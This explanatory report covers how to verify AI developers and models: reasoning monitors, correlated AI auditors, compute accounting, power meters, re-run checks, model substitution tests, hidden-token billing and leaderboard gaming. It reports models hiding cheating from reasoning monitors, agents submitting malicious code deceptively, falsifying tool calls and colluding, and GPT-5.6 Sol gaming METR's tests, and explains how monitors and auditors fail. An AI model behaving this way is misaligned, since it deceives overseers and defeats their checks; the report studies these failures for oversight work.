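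Future AI designs may leave less text for monitors to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, though they didn't necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

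### Why training against the reasoning spoils it

A developer who finds cheating in a model's reasoning might want to penalise such passages during training. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and mentions it in 80% of those cases, so a monitor that relies on these mentions flags 8% of all tasks. After training, the monitor flags only 1%. The model may now cheat on 1.25% of tasks and still mention it in 80% of those cases, or it may still cheat on 10% and mention it in only a tenth of them. Telling which happened requires evidence that the training did not target, such as test tasks on which the model's actions themselves reveal cheating.

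A developer can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that rewarding short reasoning can remove information that a monitor needs but the task doesn't. Rewarding results alone may also have this effect. Young reports that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year calling the monitoring of models' reasoning valuable but "fragile".

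*Monitorability Is Trainable* also presents evidence that training can help. After models were trained specifically to write reasoning that helps monitors, monitors predicted the models' safety behaviour better on three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it makes the monitorability score a training target, so a developer who uses the method should keep some tests, and preferably some monitors, out of the training.

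A monitor should ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content or length of the model's reasoning. It should also ask for faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that comparison to reveal damage. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness evaluations but use different methods, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its frontier safety framework reports.

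### AI auditors that make the same mistakes

Asking an agent to check its own work is a poor alternative to reading its reasoning. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than identical actions not attributed to them. The bias was strongest when the model acted and gave its rating in the same turn. Testing a model on someone else's actions can therefore overstate how well it monitors itself.

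A separate AI auditor avoids that bias but may still miss the same faults as the agent. With different miss rates, *p*A for the agent and *p*B for the auditor, the formula for two checks whose misses have correlation ρ becomes

P(both miss) = *p*A*p*B + ρ√[*p*A(1 − *p*A)*p*B(1 − *p*B)]

Suppose the agent misses 10% of faults and the auditor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, the share rises to 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.16), or 8%. If both have the same miss rate *p* and ρ = 1, the share is *p*, so the auditor catches none of the faults the agent misses.

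Adding more auditors doesn't solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent opinions that *n* equally correlated auditors provide:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent auditors. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no number of them would count as more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation in nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges labelled pairs of statements, for instance by deciding whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent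 judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

Those judges were labelling sentences, so an audit of agent logs might produce a different correlation. Some of the "errors" were probably reasonable answers to questions people disagree about. But a monitor has no good reason to assume that auditors from different vendors make independent mistakes.

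The correlation is likely to be higher if the auditor shares components with the agent. A document containing hostile instructions may mislead two copies of the same model in the same way. Ghanem and Al-Bander represent this with a simple model from reliability engineering. With probability *g*, a shared component makes every reviewer miss the fault. Otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q*. The probability that a fault escapes all *k* reviewers is

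*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*^*k*

If *g* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, one reviewer misses 37% of faults, two together miss 30.7%, and three miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 30.07%. Adding more reviewers can never bring the figure below 30%. If their misses were independent, two reviewers who each missed 37% would together miss about 14%.

The floor depends on the assumption that some faults defeat every similar reviewer. In an alternative model, some faults are harder to catch than others, but none is certain to escape. Ghanem and Al-Bander matched both models to a 10% miss rate and the same correlation between pairs of reviewers. With nine reviewers, 4.64% of faults escaped in the model with a floor and 0.94% in the other. A monitor can't tell from data on pairs which model is right, and would need to test panels of at least three reviewers on planted faults.

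Removing shared components doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different people, and presumably different models, can make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

### Three grades and the weakest link

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed.

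| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
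| 2 | An outside organisation that the monitored party pays | At most a cloud service | Someone who falsified a record before fixing it under an outside checkpoint |
| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Someone who broke the hardware attestation |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a monitored party needs to exploit only one weakness to get a pass it doesn't deserve. It can get a captured auditor to approve anything, or alter the evidence so that an independent auditor reaches the wrong verdict. If a regulator appoints the auditor (grade 3) but the auditor runs the agent's own model (0) on the agent's own account of events (0), the audit gets a 0.

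If the firm won't disclose which components the two systems share, the protocol caps the grade for shared components at 1. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person who can withhold the opinion has to sign it.

The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, is a sensible warning, but it can hide large differences in performance. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate results for two audits with an overall grade of 1. One has a regulator-appointed auditor with an unrelated model but relies on the provider's logs, and it detects none of the faults that are hardest for it to catch. The other is an internal audit with an unrelated model and attested records, and it detects 51.6% of its hardest faults. A monitor should therefore publish all three grades, as the protocol requires.

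By the same calculations, an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs would surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived this figure from assumptions, though readers could easily mistake it for a test result. They assumed that each system misses 10% of faults and that shared causes account for 90% of those misses, which gives the second agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. They then assumed a 60% chance that the team would report it, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values for the share of misses with shared causes and the chance of reporting give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any checking by the human team itself.

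### An AI analyst from the incident under investigation

Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. This was an obvious conflict, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Under the protocol, Sol's audit of those agents would get a grade of 0 on shared components. Most of the other agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, and the protocol would cap the grade for auditing them at 1 unless OpenAI disclosed what that model had in common with Sol.

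The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow, and they frequently failed to highlight the most important findings.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst running on the same model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

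Wijk and colleagues saw no specific instance of an analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have detected one. During the incident, Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. The researchers also worried that reading the transcripts might make an analyst more inclined to collude with the agents in them.

The case for using Sol anyway is that people could not have done the work in the time available. The researchers judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. Without AI help, they could have read only a tiny part of the material and would have had little idea which part to choose.

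The conflict also affects some findings more than others. When an analyst reports that an agent falsified a result, a researcher can check the passage it cites, but there is no passage to check when the analyst reports finding nothing. The count of 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls is therefore a minimum. Summaries of agents' motives are also hard to trust, because Wijk and colleagues couldn't always read enough of a transcript to confirm what the analyst had written.

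A future investigation could measure how much an AI analyst misses by planting known incidents in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the analyst finds. It could also give a random sample of the transcripts to another vendor's model. The developer would then have to let a competitor's model read its unredacted transcripts, or run such a model on its own premises.

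## Check what a developer declares about training and serving models

A model developer may declare how much computation it used and for what, which data and procedure produced a model, and which model it serves to customers. These claims cover work that fills whole data centres, and the developer usually writes the only detailed records of it. But a monitor can also use evidence the developer doesn't write, such as a cloud provider's bill or the chips' power use, and can repeat some of the work to see whether it gives the declared result.

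### Balance declared work against capacity

Some laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, apply only above 10^26 training operations. A monitor who rechecked the arithmetic for every declared run would still miss any undeclared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called compute accounting, in which the monitor estimates how much computation the chips did in total and subtracts the declared work. If little is left over, those chips could not have done a large undeclared run.

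Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they wait for data and for one another, so the monitor assumes they average 40% of it. Over 90 days they could do 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 operations, or about 6.2 × 10^25. The balance for this invented developer looks like this:

| Item | Operations (× 10^25) |
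|---|---|
| Capacity available | 6.2 |
| Declared training run | −4.0 |
| Declared service to customers | −1.5 |
| Declared idle time and repairs | −0.4 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.3 |

Whether a remainder of 0.3 is worrying depends on the measurement error. If the standard error is 5% (0.31) for the capacity estimate and 3% (0.17) for the 5.5 of declared work, and the two errors are independent, the remainder has a standard error of √(0.31² + 0.17²), or about 0.35. An honest developer could therefore easily show a remainder of 0.3.

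To accuse no more than 5% of honest developers, the monitor should raise an alarm only when the unexplained computation exceeds 1.64 × 0.35 × 10^25 operations, or about 0.58 × 10^25. For the monitor to catch a hidden run 95% of the time, the run has to be twice that size, about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly a fifth of the developer's capacity. Adding up several quarters helps with random errors, which partly cancel, but not with an error in the 40% figure, which points the same way every quarter.

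The 40% is also the hardest number to check. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of peak speed a chip achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. A developer with something to hide has a reason to understate it, because a low figure makes its capacity look smaller. One option they describe removes that incentive by assuming the declared work ran efficiently. The monitor divides the declared operations by the best rate the chips could plausibly achieve, and treats any remaining chip-hours as unexplained. But an honest developer with slow code then can't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers speed up their code, perhaps with compensation.

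The monitor must also count operations the same way on both sides of the balance. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, if the monitor included repeated operations in the chips' total but not in the declared total, the declared run of 4.0 in the table would come with another 2.0 that looked hidden.

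If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's records can supply the total computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's computation from allocation logs and bills, as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. The developer doesn't write the bills, so they are independent unless the cloud company owns the developer or is its partner. However, bills record how long the chips were rented, not what they did. A customer can also spread a run across several providers, so the providers probably need to share information for the audit to work.

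### What a power meter can exclude

A power meter on the supply cable gives the monitor a record that doesn't pass through the developer's chips or software. But the energy used per operation varies widely, so a chip doing many low-energy operations can draw the same power as one doing a few high-energy ones.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work perfect power readings could fail to rule out if a developer was trying to evade detection. The calculation uses measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip and assumes that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. In the worst case, the hidden work came to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in that format over the period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use less precise arithmetic, which the chip does faster. A developer may not be able to reach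 that limit in practice, but in a test on an actual chip, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of its capacity.

The limit falls to 0.34 if the monitor re-runs the declared work on its own chips, measures the energy, and can also observe the developer's clock speed. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed, and without it the limit stays near 1. With every restriction that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit falls to 0.059, but I would not plan an inspection around that figure because one of the restrictions is an assumption about what sort of work the cheater is hiding.

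A meter may be better at showing what kind of work is going on. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. When the developer made no attempt to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best of eight evasion strategies hid training in up to 73% of these observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs using that strategy, which increased the computation needed for training by 93–267% in small-scale trials. The detector was tested on simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off.

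A detector can instead learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. The one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) detected an undeclared training run 100% of the time when the developer did nothing to disguise it, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of declared text generation. But its alarm was also on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. An alarm therefore indicates only that the work is undeclared, and the monitor still has to find out what was running.

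### Nuclear inspectors and chip inspectors

Nuclear inspectors already work with accounts that rarely balance exactly. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to check what a plant made as well as what equipment it has. The operator declares its opening and closing stock, and what arrived and left in between. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a sample of the declared items and work out whether the figures balance. The difference, known as material unaccounted for, is rarely zero, and they judge it against the expected measurement error.

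However, an inspector who doubts a uranium figure can weigh the drum again next month, while a chip's finished computation leaves nothing to weigh. The chips themselves remain, so Shavit proposes making them keep a trace of their work. At random times, each chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a registry of everything the developer owns, examine them for tampering, and require the developer to produce a training record that explains each fingerprint.

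The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the size of the run. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample for a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved a fingerprint about every ten days. For a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take 60 inspections a year, and catching a run of 2.56 × 10^24 would take 2,980. To catch any run of 10^25 operations on ten million faster chips worldwide, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, each checking a thousand chips a year, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

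Both systems fail if the developer doesn't declare all its chips. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few factories make advanced ones. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and many lack the necessary security features. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on covert compute, add that tamper-resistant readouts and attested monitoring software for chips do not yet exist. For now, a monitor has to rely on bills, chip counts and meters.

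A developer can also make its totals add up by declaring work that never happened. In the table above, a fictitious run of 10^25 operations would hide a real, undeclared run of the same size. The monitor therefore has to check that the declared runs took place.

### Re-run randomly chosen parts of the training

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit describes a method that takes less, called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights (also called checkpoints) at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used. The monitor picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots, loads the first of each pair, repeats the training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the second.

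In *SciCheck*, a system for checking published research, the scientist records the starting snapshot, the data batches and the final weights for each segment of training. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines fingerprints of these records in a Merkle tree and posts the root publicly. The random draw that selects segments to check must come after the root is posted, and the scientist may then delete the rest. According to *SciCheck* (2026), the scientist never has to store more than one pass's worth of snapshots plus the segments already drawn. This limit matters because a single snapshot of a large model can take up terabytes.

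Suppose a training run of a million steps is split into 10,000 segments of 100 steps each. Re-running 59 of them takes about 0.6% of the compute used for training. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments, the sampling formula gives a 95% chance that the draw includes at least one of them. But if the developer used forbidden data in only ten segments, the draw would miss all ten about 94% of the time. Re-running a sample is therefore a good way to check that the developer did most of the training as declared, but it is likely to miss a brief departure.

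Even an honest re-run won't match the original exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different chips, or the same chip with a different low-level schedule, can therefore produce different numbers from the same calculation. These differences grow over many training steps.

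The monitor has to allow a tolerance. *SciCheck* measures how far the re-run ends from the declared weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If honest re-runs usually end within 1% of that movement, a monitor might accept anything under 2%, but a dishonest change that shifts the weights by less than that will also pass. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) addresses the same problem in AI workflows by repeating a step several times and comparing the median difference with a threshold. Repetition reduces the chance that one odd run decides the verdict, but it cannot expose a false declaration if the difference it causes is within the threshold.

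A match shows that the declared data and settings lead from one snapshot to the next, within the tolerance. It doesn't show which chips did the work or when, or whether the developer also trained another model. Shavit reports that later researchers forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning check. His own purpose is harder to meet, because the developer knows the true training history and may be willing to spend more on faking a convincing one than the original run cost. He proposes that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, and start every run from weights generated by a short random seed. Baker and colleagues also propose that monitors inspect the code and data, since someone could design either to mislead a re-run. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

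The re-run requires the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer first hands over only fingerprints of its records, then loads the records into the cluster, and the monitor learns whether the records passed.

### A provable record with a self-declared field

Website owners have the narrower question of whether a developer used their pages as training data after they asked it not to. *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences* (Reilly, 2026) proposes that a developer's web crawler create a record for every page it fetches. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards but has not endorsed the draft.

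Each record holds a fingerprint of the page, a fingerprint of the file in which the site stated its preferences, the preferences that the crawler's operator read there, and a "usage-category" for what the operator did with the page. At least once a day, the operator combines its records in a Merkle tree and signs the root. A website's owner can then request every record about the site. The records are sorted by web address, and the operator also supplies proofs for the entries just before and after the site's, so the owner would see a gap if the operator left a record out.

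In Reilly's example, a site's owner allows search engines to use its pages but forbids AI training. The operator's record lists the use as "search" and the site's preferences as "honored". The owner can confirm that the page and the preference file are the ones the site served, that the operator read the preferences correctly, and that they permit search. But the operator entered "search" itself, and all of these checks would still succeed if it had also added the page to a training set.

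Reilly calls this the central limitation and says that no protocol design can remove it, because outsiders can't observe what happens to a page inside the company. The record is useful because a false one is specific, signed and permanent, so a leaked document or a court order could later expose it. Training records might also expose it, since a monitor re-running segments of training could search the declared data for the page. However, developers usually clean up text before training, so the page's fingerprint may have changed.

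The operator can also omit a record entirely, which Reilly considers easier than falsifying one. A website can detect the omission only if the crawler signs its requests and the website compares the records with its own server logs.

### Test which model is answering

A company that sells access to a model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one without saying so, such as an older release or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. If the substitute costs a quarter as much to run and answers 20% of requests, the company cuts its running costs by 15% without most customers noticing.

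When the advertised model's weights are public, an auditor can run the real model and compare its answers with the provider's. Language models choose words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many answers statistically. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured how often one such test detected a substitution when it was set to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. When the provider substituted quantised versions of smaller models, the test detected fewer than 20% of cases and usually close to 5%, which is little better than chance. It worked better on larger models, but was no better than chance when the provider mixed answers from the real model and the substitute, with 20% coming from the substitute.

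*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a test that detects mixed answers more often. It also notes that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and treat them differently. The auditor's questions should therefore look like those of ordinary customers.

These tests can also wrongly flag honest providers, who choose how random the answers should be, add their own standing instructions and run different software, usually without telling anyone. As *API-TAIL* (2026) explains, an auditor who compares the service with a single reference copy will mistake some of these choices for substitution. The auditor should instead ask whether any reasonable way of running the advertised model would produce these answers. That makes accusations fairer, but it also makes substitution easier to hide. If the weights are secret, the auditor also needs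 a reference copy from the developer, who could supply the substitute instead of the advertised model.

Re-running logged requests is a much more precise test when the provider cooperates. The provider logs each request with the random numbers it used, and the monitor re-runs a sample. Baker and colleagues identified six reasons why a repeated request might give a different answer and found a fairly simple remedy for each. For instance, some models' answers depend on which other requests the chip was processing at the time, so the monitor has to repeat the whole batch. They conclude that exact repetition looks feasible, so the monitor would not have to allow for differences between the original and repeated answers.

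The log has to contain the answers that customers actually received. Otherwise, the provider could log a good model's answers while sending customers a cheaper model's. Comparing the log with customers' own copies would reveal this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more general outside record, in which the monitor fingerprints and timestamps everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The provider would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

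### Proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check an answer without re-running the model or seeing its weights. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the fingerprinted weights produce that answer from the customer's request. The proof treats the model's arithmetic as a set of very long sums. In a procedure called sumcheck, the customer sends a random number in each round and the provider's reply halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A provider with a false total would have to guess the random numbers in advance to pass the check.

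Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one takes much longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time with the zkLLM system would take about 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. The times below are scaled from the rates in Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens | Qualification |
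|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | About 12 minutes | Ordinary processors |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 6.5 minutes | Proves one pass over existing text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 16–24 seconds | Doesn't yet hide the weights |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | About 19 seconds | The vendor's own figure |

These systems use different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, proving is now fast enough that a provider could plausibly prove a random sample of its answers. Proofs of training are further from being practical. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

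Proofs that need less computation rest on less certain assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof in which the provider commits to the model's intermediate values and reveals a few of them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The proof's security depends on different models producing distinguishable intermediate values. This assumption is based on observation and could fail for a substitute model built to resemble the original.

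Even a perfect proof covers only the model that matches the published fingerprint. For a regulator to confirm that customers get the version that passed safety tests, the testers must record that version's fingerprint during testing.

Attested hardware can verify the model far more quickly, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the chip's sealed area, as Xia and colleagues note. Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and a provider always has that access to its own chips. He therefore proposes that inspectors examine a sample of them for damage.

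### Audit the bill for hidden reasoning

Customers usually pay by the token, including for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Most large providers show customers at most a summary of that reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example call in which the provider billed for 2,624 reasoning tokens that the customer never saw. If the provider had reported 3,149, or 20% more, the customer would have seen the same answer.

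*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation, which can take two forms. The provider can report tokens that the model never produced, which is falsification, or make the model reason at needless length, which is closer to gaming. An accurate count would not reveal the second form, because the model did produce every token on the bill. An auditor would also have to judge whether the extra reasoning improved the answer.

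An auditor can check a bill for a model's reasoning by predicting from the question and answer how much reasoning the model probably needed, then flagging bills far above the prediction. *Token Inflation* (2026) found that a provider could raise the predictions of one such tool, PALACE, partly because the provider may supply PALACE's training data. The paper describes a general paradox in these audits, in which the provider supplies or influences much of the evidence used to check its own bill.

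An auditor with confidential access to the full reasoning could expose invented tokens by counting the tokens directly and re-running a sample of the requests. To detect padding, the auditor could run the same model on the same questions without the provider's added instructions and compare the lengths. If the provider's version consistently produces twice as much reasoning without better answers, customers have grounds to dispute the bill even though its token counts are correct.

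## Read a metric that the monitored party has reason to improve

A provider that charges by the token profits from needless reasoning, so its bill can count every token correctly and still mislead the customer. Test scores and incident rates have the same weakness if a developer's sales or its permission to release a model depend on them.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the price of gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in the 1970s, when he was writing about British monetary policy. Statistical relationships that had looked stable broke down once the authorities tried to use them to set policy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his warning that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is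 a later paraphrase.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which can indicate how much pupils know until passing them becomes the purpose of teaching. Unlike Goodhart's law, which is about the measure itself, Campbell's law also covers the damage to the teaching.

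Neither law gives the size of the effect. A simplified version of a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 helps with that. Suppose a developer can raise its score by real improvement, *a*, or by gaming, *g*, so that the score is *a* + *g*. Improvement costs *a*²/2 and gaming costs *cg*²/2, where a higher *c* makes gaming more expensive. If each point earns a reward *w*, the developer chooses *a* and *g* to maximise

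*w*(*a* + *g*) − *a*²/2 − *cg*²/2

It does best with *a* = *w* and *g* = *w*/*c*, the levels at which a little more of either would cost as much as it earned. With a reward of 1 per point, two developers who differ only in their cost of gaming get these results:

| Cost of gaming, *c* | Real improvement | Gaming | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first developer's score is twice as high as the second's, although both made the same real improvement. The first developer put twice as much into gaming (1) as into improvement (0.5). Differences in score mostly reflected model quality before anyone rewarded the score, but now they also reflect how easily each developer can game the test.

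In this version gaming wastes money but leaves real improvement unchanged. Holmström and Milgrom were more concerned with tasks that compete for the same people's attention. Adding a cost of *kag* represents that competition, because work on one task then makes the other more expensive. The developer's best choices become

*a* = *w*(*c* − *k*)/(*c* − *k*²) and *g* = *w*(1 − *k*)/(*c* − *k*²)

With *k* = 0.4, the developer that can game the metric easily scores 2.06 but improves its model by only 0.29, while the other scores 1.20 and improves its model by 0.87. The higher-scoring developer has now improved its model only a third as much, which is an example of Campbell's distortion.

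A monitor can't observe *a*, *g* or *c* directly. It can make gaming harder, for instance by keeping the test questions secret, and it can look for evidence of improvement that gaming the test wouldn't produce.

### Publish the best of many tries

A developer can also get an inflated score through luck. Suppose it has ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's test score varies randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so publishing only that score overstates the model's performance by about 3 points. With two versions the overstatement is about 1.1 points, and with 27 it is about 4.

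Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Their study of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

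The size of the benefit is in dispute. In one place, the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these figures depend on a spread of scores the researchers picked arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena correctly answered that the gap is only noise because the margins of error overlap. But a developer that publishes the best of several scores benefits from noise. If the margins of about 20 points either way are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high.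 Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5. The two sides may therefore disagree mostly about how many votes each version collects before the developer chooses.

Versions that really differ give a developer more to choose from. Two variants of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Visitors' votes don't capture everything that a buyer cares about, which weakens Arena's argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a Llama 4 model customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then had to add the version that the public could download, because the earlier score belonged to a different model.

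Developers can also train on the leaderboard's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't carry over to the live leaderboard. The researchers point to a 98.6% correlation between the two. However, a correlation observed before developers trained for the benchmark is the kind of regularity that Goodhart expected to collapse, so it can't settle the dispute. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

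Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. If the public can try a model on the site before its official release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

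Fresh votes remove the benefit of luck only if they replace the old ones. If Arena pooled 3,000 early votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about 60% of the overstatement would remain. The rules don't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the early ones still count. They also don't require anyone to publish the rejected versions' scores. Singh and colleagues had requested this, along with a cap on private versions, such as three at a time. Willison had complained that Arena's first response to the paper didn't address this point.

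A regulator who receives a leaderboard score should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested. Having someone retest the chosen version on new material is even better, because the luck that helped it win the first time won't carry over.

### Decide how to count cheating

Sometimes the model games the test without any help from its developer, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

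METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
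| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

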